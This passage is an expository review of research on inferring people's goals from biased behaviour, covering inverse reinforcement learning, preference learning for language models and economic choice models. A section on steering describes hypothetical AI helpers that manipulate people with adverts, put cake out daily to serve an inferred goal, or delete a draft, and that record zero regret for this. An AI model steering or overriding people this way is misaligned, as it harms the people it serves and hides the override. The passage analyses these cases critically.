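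These inferences depend on the observer having the right model of human error. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat systematically biased people as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess, made before seeing any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. The noise-only observer concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the big one.

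A rough model was often good enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did better than one who assumed the errors were random, and so did an observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another. But both observers already knew that the behaviour was a mistake of roughly that kind, which an observer of Ruth would still have to work out.

### Which mistakes a noise-only model survives

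In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how human behaviour can differ from the assumed model and still lead to a correct inference. They assume unlimited data, so any error in the inference must come from the model.

If the observer needs only to identify the person's best policy, the Boltzmann model works as long as the best action in every situation is also the one she is most likely to take. This holds even if her mistakes are systematic and all push the same way.

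For Ruth, who chooses between two dishes, this means she must resist displayed cake more than half the time. The scoring rule approached the same threshold as her record got longer. With more dishes, a bias that acts much less often can still lead to a wrong inference. If she takes cake on one display day in ten and splits the other display days evenly among 20 salads she likes equally well, she picks cake more often than any single salad, and the model infers that cake is best.

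Often a helper also needs to know how the person ranks the other policies, so that it can make trade-offs. For this purpose, the Boltzmann model tolerates error only in the overall level of noise. Suppose Ruth takes salad at 95% of ordinary lunches but at only 60% of lunches with cake on display. The model correctly infers that salad is always better. But it estimates how much better from the log-odds of her choices, which are 2.94 on ordinary days and 0.41 on display days, so it infers that salad matters about seven times as much to her when no cake is on display. The inferred goal therefore includes part of her bias, even though she usually resists the cake.

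A model that assumes people always choose optimally has no tolerance at all.

### Do small modelling errors stay small?

Ruth's bias is a large departure from the noise-only model. Smaller errors in the model of people might do little harm, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a reason to doubt this and a reason to believe it.

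One way to measure the error of a model of a person is its KL divergence from her real behaviour, which is the average number of extra bits needed to record her choices using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. When actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small divergence can provably make the inferred reward wrong by a large fraction of the greatest possible error.

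The proof constructs a hypothetical person who, under one particular goal, is vastly more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the actions in the data, but no more likely than it predicts to take almost identical actions. These spikes in probability are so narrow that they barely affect the average divergence, yet they completely change which goal best explains the data. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist. The hypothetical person's error is neither noise nor a bias with a recognisable cue, so it has little bearing on absorption.

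Their positive result assumes that the person's behaviour responds smoothly to her goals. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made her less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. The technical name is strong log-concavity, and its strength is a number c. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\times\,(\text{average KL divergence})$$

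where θ* is the true reward, written as a list of numbers, and θ̃ is the inferred one. (This formula measures divergence in natural units, one of which is about 1.44 bits.) Halving the model's error therefore halves the largest possible expected error in the reward.

The bound can still be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a version for short-sighted people. Suppose there are five actions and rewards of at most 1, and the observer thinks the person multiplies future rewards by 0.99 at each step when she really uses 0.9. The formula then allows a divergence of about 1,300 bits per choice, although recording which of the five actions she took requires fewer than three. So the theorem shows that better models reduce the worst case, but not that any particular bias does little damage.

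The experiments are more reassuring. Hong and colleagues gave simulated people false beliefs about how their environment worked, in three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. In the grid worlds, they also made the simulated people short-sighted. With these systematic biases, small errors in the observer's model of the people led to small errors in the inferred reward.

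Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer a model that mixed this program with a nearly perfect player. The observer located the players' intended landing pad more accurately as the imitator's share of the mixture increased. This is encouraging, but adding more of the imitator improves the model in every respect at once, while researchers who improve a model by hand may correct one bias and leave another in place.

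The size of the model error also depends on the pattern of a person's mistakes, not only on their number. Suppose an observer models Ruth and her colleague as both wanting salad and choosing it 95% of the time. Ruth takes cake whenever it is on display, which is one day in five, and her colleague eats cake just as often but on random days. The model's divergence from Ruth's behaviour is about 0.92 bits per lunch, more than four times the 0.20 bits for her colleague, because her choice of cake consistently follows the display.

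Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object to measuring error by the numerical distance between the true and inferred reward functions. If Ruth slightly wants salad, her reward function is numerically almost the same as that of someone who slightly wants to avoid it, yet the two have opposite goals. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. By this measure, even a tiny error about the person's discount rate can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, at which point the two are nearly unrelated. The same is true of a slight error about how the environment works. Getting the noise level wrong does no harm.

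The discounting result arises because rewards can cancel at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a reward function includes a payment of 900 now and a charge of 1,000 at the next step. For someone who multiplies future rewards by 0.90, the two cancel exactly, so they don't affect her behaviour and an observer can't tell whether they are there. For someone who uses 0.91, they add up to a loss of 10, which will dominate her choices if everything else she cares about is worth around 1. Increasing the payment and the charge in proportion can make this loss arbitrarily large, however close the two discount rates are.

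These are worst cases, and few people's goals contain enormous rewards and penalties that nearly cancel. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so this problem could not arise. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one isn't excluded. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Small errors in the model seem to do limited damage when the observer already knows roughly what sort of thing the person wants, but this isn't guaranteed when the goal could be anything.

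### When the observer has the right bias

Evans and colleagues dealt with the bias by putting it into the model. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this may not be enough, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts future rewards.

In their example, someone can join a gym (−1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (+30), or go home at any point for 0. She values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it beats going home. Once she has joined, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

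A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Someone who would get nothing out of being fit doesn't join either. If neither makes random slips, they behave identically at every point, so even an observer who knows how they discount can't tell which one would benefit from a training partner.

Skalse and Abate prove that for anyone whose discounting isn't exponential, behaviour usually contains too little information to identify the best policy. The meaning of "best" is also unclear, because the person's earlier and later selves disagree, for example about whether to exercise, and the observer has to decide which self's preferences to use.

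Evans and colleagues' model did better than the noise-only model because the diner's long detour would have been strange unless she was avoiding temptation. Many biased people never do anything so revealing, so the result may not hold for them.

### Preference data for language models

Developers of language models also infer rewards from people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. The usual Bradley–Terry model is a Boltzmann model with a single fixed β, so it treats every departure from the rater's real preferences as noise. That is why the bias toward a familiar format in Xing's analysis could become part of the inferred reward.

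Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to keep such biases out by varying β from one comparison to the next. A second language model estimates the probability, D, that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. Choices that look biased then have less influence on the reward.

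They tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. One has 205 questions covering eight biases and includes the Linda problem, in which people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The other has 30,000 test cases. They simulated biased raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

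The method treats bias as extra noise, which works only if some of the choices are unbiased. Suppose raters compare the same two answers many times, choose the one the bias favours three times out of four, and the detector is always right. A fixed β gives that answer the higher reward. To reverse the ranking, the method must give the biased choices a β less than a third of the β for the others. If every choice is biased, no positive β will reverse it. Ruth takes cake every time it is on display, so giving those lunches less weight would make the observer slower to reach the wrong conclusion about display days but would provide no evidence for the right one.

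The detector also depends on having questions with correct answers. The Linda question has one, because a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, and Horter and colleagues could use answers like this to check and tune their method. They couldn't do the same for whether Ruth should want cake, because that question has no correct answer.

### Steering someone can look like serving them

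These errors matter more once a helper can influence the behaviour it learns from. In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

They model this by adding a switch to the environment. The person follows her own policy unless the helper turns the switch on, in which case she follows whatever policy the helper has chosen, as though she had a new goal. Her full policy covers both cases, so the same behaviour has several explanations. One is that she is rational throughout and wants different things when the switch is on. Another is that she wants the same things throughout and the helper has overridden her.

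To separate the two, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret again, this time to measure how far the person falls short by her own reward function. A helper overrides a person's goal if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. Oddly, this definition has no natural zero point, so a helper that fails to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her.

They also show why a helper might override someone even when it is fairly sure what she wants. Suppose the canteen's assistant is 99% confident that Ruth wants salad, which is worth 1 to her at every lunch. It gives a 1% probability to a rival goal, under which salad is worth 1 on ordinary days and cake is worth v on days when it is on display. If the assistant hides the cake, she eats salad every day and gets 1 per lunch under either goal. If it puts cake out every day, she eats cake every day, which is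 worth nothing under the first goal and v under the second, so the expected value is 0.01v per lunch. An assistant that maximises expected utility will therefore put cake out every day if v is more than 100. As before, her lunches can't rule out a v that large.

Absorption makes this much easier. If the assistant has become nearly certain of the rival goal, v only needs to be slightly more than 1.

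Even an accurate account of Ruth's goal leaves some cause for worry. If she wants salad but is bad at getting it, a helper that could control her choices would serve her goal better by making her eat salad every day. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. They note that their framework doesn't yet include ideas such as self-determination, which might give the helper a reason to hold back.

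Regret can reveal that a helper has overridden someone only if the helper calculates it from that person's real goal. If there is cake on the counter every day, Ruth's regret is as high as it can be when calculated from the goal "salad". If the assistant instead uses the goal "salad unless cake is on display", and both kinds of lunch are worth 1, it will calculate zero regret and record that she gets exactly what she wants.

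## Which assumptions about how people decide can break the tie?

An assistant that could predict every lunch Ruth will ever eat would still have to work out which ones were mistakes. Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) by imagining an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

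Researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads to a perfect copy of that person, and a copy of Ruth would take the cake too. To do better than Ruth, the assistant needs a model of her errors to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. It can't choose that model by its accuracy, because both accounts of Ruth predict the same lunches. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He adds that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is one nobody wants, something like "reproductive success".

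He accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doesn't expect it to work as well in domains such as designing a city or running a company. In those domains, an observer has to assume something about how people decide that it can't learn from their behaviour. Researchers have tried several such assumptions.

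### A bias of a known kind

An observer might assume that all of Ruth's systematic errors come from hyperbolic impatience. Armstrong's keyboard example ended in a tie because the formula for the bias took as many bits in the planner as in the goal. Here the observer's method already includes a formula for impatience, so the planner only needs a number for how impatient Ruth is. If that number takes 5 bits and the exception for displayed cake still adds 20 bits to the goal, the explanation that Ruth wants salad is 15 bits shorter, which makes it about 33,000 times as probable.

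Evans and colleagues used this assumption to recover the diner's preference for the vegetarian café. But the 15 bits come from the observer's method, not from Ruth's behavior. If another customer eats the same lunches because she enjoys cake more when she has seen it, the observer will conclude that she, too, wants salad.

The observer may also assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Her underestimate is an example of the planning fallacy. An observer who attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. A helper acting on that inference could delete her draft so that she can write it again.

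Even assuming the right kind of bias may not be enough to infer what a person wants. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, an observer who knew exactly how someone discounted the future still couldn't tell whether she would benefit from getting fit.

### A planner that is close to rational

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's bias from behaviour instead of choosing one in advance. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. A program can fit what a person does by adjusting the network alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

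Learning both the rewards and the planning network from scratch doesn't work, because many combinations of the two fit the person's behaviour equally well, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the person is close to rational. They first train the network to imitate 7,000 policies from a simulated perfect planner. They then hold the network fixed while they look for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour. Finally, they adjust the network and the rewards together, which lets the network depart from rational planning where the behaviour requires it.

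How far it departs also depends on technical choices such as the length of training, as Daniel Filan pointed out when he interviewed Rohin Shah about the paper. Shah said he had used the first approach he thought of, and agreed that an explicit penalty for departing from the rational planner might be easier to control.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some of these people planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a short way ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisy version, making 12 types. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by finding the best plan for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

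| Method | Average over 12 types | Naive discounter | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network assumes only noise | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network learns the bias, starting from rational | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Network learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

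On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But for the naive discounter without noise, an exact calculation that ignored her bias did better than either network that learned it, because the networks' approximate planning caused more error than ignoring the bias did. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need to both learn from data and use knowledge of particular biases, at least until learned planners improved.

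Their results also illustrate Christiano's argument. When they adjusted the network and rewards together from scratch, the result predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves on new maps, more than any other method did. Yet planning for the rewards it inferred earned only about 3% of the maximum. The exact calculation predicted just 26% of the moves, but its inferred rewards earned 98%. (Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy hard to reach.)

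Assuming near-rationality helps to exclude the reversed goal, under which Ruth wants to avoid salad and always fails. But it favours the goal "salad unless cake is on display", because taking the cake is perfectly rational for someone who wants cake when it's on display, and not for someone who wants salad.

This problem was probably less severe in the grids because the researchers attached each reward to a square. A square couldn't be worth more to someone just because she was passing near it, so the rewards couldn't include many of the exceptions that would have made a biased person look rational.

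Outside a grid, an observer can add such exceptions freely. In the interview, Shah worried that an observer might see someone eat cake and infer that she doesn't care about her health. Filan objected that a person can care about her health and still eat some cake, and that the observer would also see her put on a seat belt. Shah replied that an observer who assumes she is rational could then conclude that she minds dying in a crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. Both points seem right. The goal must be able to depend on some details of the situation to represent someone who likes cake on special occasions, but if it can depend on every detail, the observer can explain any bias as part of the goal.

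### Goals that are known in some tasks

The fourth row of the table comes from assuming instead that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies whose rewards they knew, then froze it and used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.

Suppose Ruth plays a game for money, and everyone agrees that she wants to win as much as she can. If she keeps taking a small prize that is in view and losing a larger one that isn't, the habit must be part of her planner. An observer who applies this planner to the canteen will expect her to take displayed cake whatever she wants for lunch. Her choosing cake is then no evidence for the rival goal, which is still penalized 20 bits for its extra clause, so the observer infers the simpler goal, "salad". The observer would infer the same thing if Ruth had this habit but really did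 prefer cake on display days, so the inference could still be wrong.

The observer must also assume that Ruth decides about lunch the way she decides in the game. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. Even in their simulations, where the assumption was true, knowing some of the rewards helped less than Shah had expected. It raised the average score by only about three percentage points over starting from a rational planner, and lowered the score for noisy, overconfident people from 86.3% to 79.2%.

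Some real tasks have goals that are hard to dispute. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Because they had fixed the reward, they could treat the direction of each serve as evidence of what the server believed about her chances. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. It is less clear that a player's misjudgements about her serve would help explain her other choices, such as what to eat for lunch.

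Filan suggests creating known goals in an experiment by paying people in lottery tickets. Someone's second thousand dollars may matter less to her than her first, but two tickets give her twice the chance of the same prize, so they should be exactly twice as good as one. This works only if she values chances in proportion to their size, which is another assumption about how she decides.

### Adjusting assumed rationality one choice at a time

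Horter and colleagues' method for training language models relies on both of these assumptions. Its judge, a language model used to detect biased choices, has to recognise particular biases, and the researchers check it against a few examples with known correct answers. The weight given to a rater's choice depends on the answer chosen as well as on whether the question was a trap, so a rater who avoids the mistake in the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight.

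In the larger test, Horter and colleagues varied how often simulated raters chose the biased answer and measured how often the trained model gave the correct one. Before this training, the model was correct 42.4% of the time.

| Biased choices for each unbiased one | Correct after training with fixed rationality | Correct after training with adjusted rationality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
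| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Even when biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones by five to one, the adjusted model was more accurate than before training. In a smaller test, with only 21 questions held back for evaluation, accuracy was 49.2% with adjusted rationality and about 10% without it.

The results depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over training with fixed rationality. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The judge had tended to label the wrong answer as biased for some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts.

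Somebody therefore had to know the right answers to those examples. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for errors in judging probability, but not for Ruth's cake.

### One bias across many goals

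Ruth's trouble with displayed cake might be part of a wider habit of taking whatever tempting thing is in front of her. She also means to read a novel in the evening but picks up her phone if it is on the table, and means to keep to her shopping list but buys the chocolate by the till. If one habit explains all of this, describing it once in the planner might be simpler than writing a separate exception into every goal.

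Suppose the same pattern appears in several areas of her life. In each, she makes 100 choices, faces a temptation in 40 of them, and always gives in.

Scoring her against coin tosses, as in the earlier example of 100 lunches, doesn't help. Across ten areas, her real goals score a total of 32.8 bits and the rival goals score 1,000. After subtracting 20 bits for each of the ten exceptions, the rivals lead by 767 bits, compared with 75 for the canteen alone. Adding more areas increases the lead, because tracing many mistakes to one cause doesn't improve the score under this rule.

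The result changes if we compare complete explanations, each with a planner and a set of goals, and prefer the shortest. Suppose the general habit takes 50 bits to describe, and what tempts her in each area takes another 5. An explanation that treats her mistakes as random has to list them, which takes about 100 bits per area. The table shows how many bits each explanation uses beyond those needed to describe her real goals and a perfectly rational planner.

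| Areas of life | Random mistakes, listed one by one | An exception in every goal | One habit in the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 55 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 300 | 60 | 65 |
| 4 | 400 | 80 | 70 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

The ranking flips at the fourth area. With ten, the explanation with one habit is 100 bits shorter than the one with ten exceptions. (With three areas or fewer, the planner could contain separate exceptions at 20 bits each, so the best the true goals can do is tie.) In general, if the habit takes B bits to describe, naming each temptation takes t, and each exception takes c, the single habit gives the shorter explanation when the number of areas, D, satisfies

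$$D>\frac{B}{c-t}$$

The ranking flips only if c is larger than t, meaning that writing the exception takes more bits than naming what tempts her.

Kosoy's score with a simplicity-weighted reference distribution flips at the same point, provided the habit does little damage. The habit adds 50 + 5D bits to the shortest description of Ruth's policy, so it can raise a rival goal's score by at most that much. Ten separate exceptions would take 200 bits to describe and raise the score by only 100.

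The habit needn't appear everywhere. Suppose the observer looks at ten areas and uses one bit for each to record whether the habit applies there, which adds 10 bits to the planner. If Ruth gives in to temptation in four of the ten areas, both explanations take 80 bits. If she does so in five, the single-habit explanation is 15 bits shorter.

However, all of these calculations count the bits for each exception separately. A single utility function could instead cover Ruth's whole life and include one general clause under which she wants the tempting thing whenever it is in view. That clause takes 50 bits plus 5 for each area, the same as the habit takes in the planner, so the tie returns.

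To close the loophole, the observer has to assume that goals in different areas are unrelated, so that any pattern they share must come from the planner. Shah and colleagues' method makes this assumption by fitting one network to all the maps but a separate set of rewards to each. The assumption held for their random grids, but real people's goals do share patterns. Someone who hates crowds will avoid them at lunch and on holiday, and someone who values spontaneity might make the same choices as Ruth in every area without regretting any of them.

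The idea of planning "in the same way" everywhere is also unclear. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define it formally, because a single planner can contain a different rule for every situation. In practice, he relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

### What economists assume

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of choices over time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the field's standard model is equivalent to a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. The two make identical predictions, but economists attribute the apparent randomness of people's choices to private influences that the observer can't see, while this form of inverse reinforcement learning treats people as if they valued some randomness for its own sake.

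Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. In the canteen, an unlimited record would give the observer two numbers, how often Ruth chooses salad on ordinary days and how often she chooses it on display days. But there are nine unknowns. Four are the rewards for each dish on each kind of day, and one is her discount factor, which measures how much she values the future. The other four are her beliefs about how likely cake is to be on display tomorrow, given which dish she chooses today and whether cake is on display today.

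Rawat and Rust describe the usual restrictions. Researchers often assume they know the discount factor, which removes one unknown. They assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which removes four more. They also assume they know the reward for one "anchor action" in every situation, which removes another two. That leaves two unknowns and two observed numbers. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar set out the classic version of this result in 2002.

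The calculation starts from the fact that, in the standard model, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their values:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

In one earlier version of the example, Ruth chooses salad at 95% of ordinary lunches and 60% of lunches with cake on display. If her choice today doesn't affect tomorrow's display, only today's rewards matter. If we also anchor salad's value at 0, cake must be worth −2.94 on ordinary days and −0.41 on display days.

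The restrictions allow only this answer, and it fits Ruth's choices perfectly. But it is right only if she decides as the model assumes. If a bias makes displayed cake harder for her to resist, the answer is wrong, because the bias appears in it as a smaller dislike of cake.

Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can produce false rewards behind a perfect fit. They also point out that the reward function

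$$\hat r(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

always fits perfectly. It rewards each action according to how often the person takes it, which makes it the economists' counterpart of the copying function.

Some anchors are more believable than others. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, Peter Lee and colleagues set the value of stopping for good to zero, assuming that a reader who stops gets nothing further from the story. No option in the canteen makes as believable an anchor. Even skipping lunch might feel different to Ruth on a day when she has to walk past cake.

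Assuming rational expectations can also cause absorption. If Ruth takes cake because she wrongly thinks the salad has run out, an economist who assumes that her beliefs are accurate has to explain her choice through her rewards.

### Procrastination or waiting for a better day

Economists have tried to detect impatience from when people finish tasks. Doing so is harder than it looks, as Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show. Their model uses a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting:

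$$U_t=u_t+b\,(\delta u_{t+1}+\delta^2u_{t+2}+\cdots)$$

Here u is the utility in each period, δ is the ordinary discount factor, and b measures present bias. At b = 1 the person is consistent over time, and at b = 0.7 she gives future utility only 70% of the weight it would otherwise have.

A consistent person may also put things off, because tomorrow might be a better day for the task. Heidhues and Strack give the example of a parent who has promised to take a child to a play and, in their calculation, has five days to do it. Each day's payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, depending on how busy the parent is. On the last day, the parent has to go whatever the payoff, which averages 0. So on the fourth day the parent goes if the payoff is above 0, which happens half the time. Waiting on the third day is therefore worth 0.25, and the parent goes that day only if the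 payoff is higher, which has a 37.5% chance. The chance of going is about 26% on the first day and rises each day, even though the parent has no bias.

Heidhues and Strack prove that this ambiguity is general. They assume that payoffs come from the same distribution in every period and that the observer knows the exact probability of finishing at each point, but not the payoffs. In this model, no one becomes less likely to finish as the deadline approaches. Any pattern of this kind fits any degree of present bias, given a suitable distribution of payoffs. This holds whether people fully foresee their bias or don't foresee it at all.

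In another of their examples, two people have ten days to pay a parking fine before they owe an extra $5. One is consistent and the other has a present bias of 0.7, and they also differ in how much trouble it is for them to pay on a given day. If the fine is still unpaid in the final period, each is slightly more likely than not to pay it then, and their probabilities of paying differ by less than one percentage point in any period. Other economists told Heidhues and Strack that they had found the same ambiguity in real New York City parking fine records.

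Researchers often get an answer by assuming that payoffs follow a particular distribution. Heidhues and Strack tested this with the data from the play. They gave an imaginary analyst the exact probabilities, the correct discount factor, and the correct mean and spread of the payoffs, but not their distribution. The true value of b was 1, but the analyst's estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, depending on which common distribution the analyst assumed. The best-fitting distribution matched the data so closely that the analyst would have had little reason to suspect an error.

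This also affects the case of Alice, who left her paper until the last of nine days. The models of her delay include the assumption that the work was equally unpleasant every day. If the unpleasantness varied and nobody recorded how, her delay would be consistent with any amount of impatience, including none.

The tie may be easier to break if the observer also learns, in each period, how much the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. As the deadline approaches, this amount should fall quickly if she is waiting for a better day and more slowly if she is present-biased. In the play example, five periods of such data reveal almost nothing about b, but 20 periods are enough to estimate it precisely if the observer already knows the discount factor.

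### Biases as efficient uses of limited thought

Many psychologists see biases as shortcuts that usually give good results for little effort. An observer could assume that people use these shortcuts efficiently, making mistakes only when avoiding them would take more effort than it was worth.

Suppose Ruth always takes the nearest salad without reading the labels. Reading them would take effort equivalent to losing 0.1 units of utility, and on one day in ten it would lead her to a salad that she likes better by 0.5. The average gain is 0.05, so reading them isn't worth the effort. An observer who assumes that Ruth weighs effort against gain needn't conclude that she wants the nearest salad for its own sake. This assumption can be tested, because Ruth should start reading the labels if she develops an allergy that makes the wrong salad 50 units worse.

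Rawat and Rust describe a method of this kind that William Hoiles and colleagues developed and applied to YouTube comments. It assumes that attention takes effort and that people choose how much to give, then uses their choices to estimate both their rewards and how much effort attention takes. Rawat and Rust add that there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether such people choose badly because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

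The assumption that people make only mistakes that would take a lot of thought to avoid suits errors in difficult calculations, such as looking only three moves ahead at chess. It works badly for temptation. Ruth can see without any thought that she could take the salad instead of the cake. Under this assumption, taking the cake can't be a mistake, so the observer has to conclude that she wants it.

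One could reply that resisting cake takes effort too. Suppose salad is worth 1 to Ruth and cake is worth 0, but the effort of resisting displayed cake subtracts 2. Choosing salad then leaves her with −1, so she takes the cake. Now suppose that resisting takes no effort and displayed cake is worth 2. Cake again beats salad by 1. Her choices are the same in both cases, but if the assistant hid the cake, she would be better off in the first case and worse off in the second.

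## Can changing the situation reveal which it was?

If hiding the cake would help Ruth under one explanation of her behavior but leave her worse off under the other, an assistant might try to find out which is true by changing the situation and watching what she does. Two explanations that fit every lunch so far may predict different behavior at a lunch served under new conditions.

Changing the situation works best for detecting false beliefs. Ruth may be taking cake because she thinks the salad has run out. The staff can test this by putting up a sign saying there is plenty left and seeing whether she goes back to salad. A bias is harder to test for because there is usually no single fact to correct. Researchers have instead changed the results people get, the information in front of them, and what happens if they do nothing.

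### Making an option fail on purpose

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when a machine can tell from someone's choices whether a bias has shaped them. Their model is a multi-armed bandit, in which a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. She starts with rough beliefs about each option and updates them by Bayes's theorem after every result. To choose, she draws a random guess about each option's success rate from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess, a rule called Thompson sampling. She tries most options early on and then settles on whichever seems best.

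The bias affects how the user records results. She may record a failure as a success, or the reverse, and then reason perfectly from the faulty record. The observer sees which options she picks, but not the results or how she records them. If the options are dishes and a success is a meal that Ruth actually enjoys, then a dish's success rate measures how much she likes it, and the observer has the familiar problem of working out what she likes from what she orders.

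One of the paper's two models is a static bias, in which the chance of misreading a result never changes. The user records a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to her to succeed with probability

$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu)$$

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user chooses exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed with probability ν. The two users start with the same beliefs, and whenever their records so far match, their beliefs still match. They therefore have the same probability of picking each option and of recording a success from it, so observing more rounds can't tell them apart.

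In one simulation, a user recognises a real success with probability u = 0.75 and records a failure as a success with probability v = 0.15. Her four options succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time, but she behaves like an unbiased user whose options succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. In another simulation, u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, so the user is more likely to record a failure as a success than to recognise a real success. She comes to favour whatever is worst for her, and her choices match those of someone with the opposite tastes.

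An observer who sees only choices must be wrong about one of the two users at least half the time. In the simulations, two trained classifiers and the best possible statistical rule were each correct about 50% of the time, even with 800 choices.

In the other model, confirmation bias, the misreading depends on what the user already believes. She always records successes correctly, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to record its failures as successes, which makes her more confident still. With the settings in one simulation, a user who expected an option to succeed 90% of the time would misread 99% of its failures.

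Such a user can get stuck on an inferior option. Biechy and colleagues simulated 4,000 of them choosing among four options that succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The users' initial beliefs favoured the 50% option, and 1,824 of them became trapped on it. Relative to always choosing the best option, the biased users had lost about 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. An observer who inferred preferences directly from their choices would conclude that the trapped users liked the 50% option best.

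To expose this bias, the observer makes the user repeatedly choose an option she is already confident in and ensures that it fails every time. Suppose she initially puts its success rate at 5/6 and gives that belief the weight of six past trials. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user puts the rate at 5/22, or 23%, and will probably choose something else. A biased user who has recorded all 16 failures as successes puts it at 21/22, or 95%, and keeps choosing the option.

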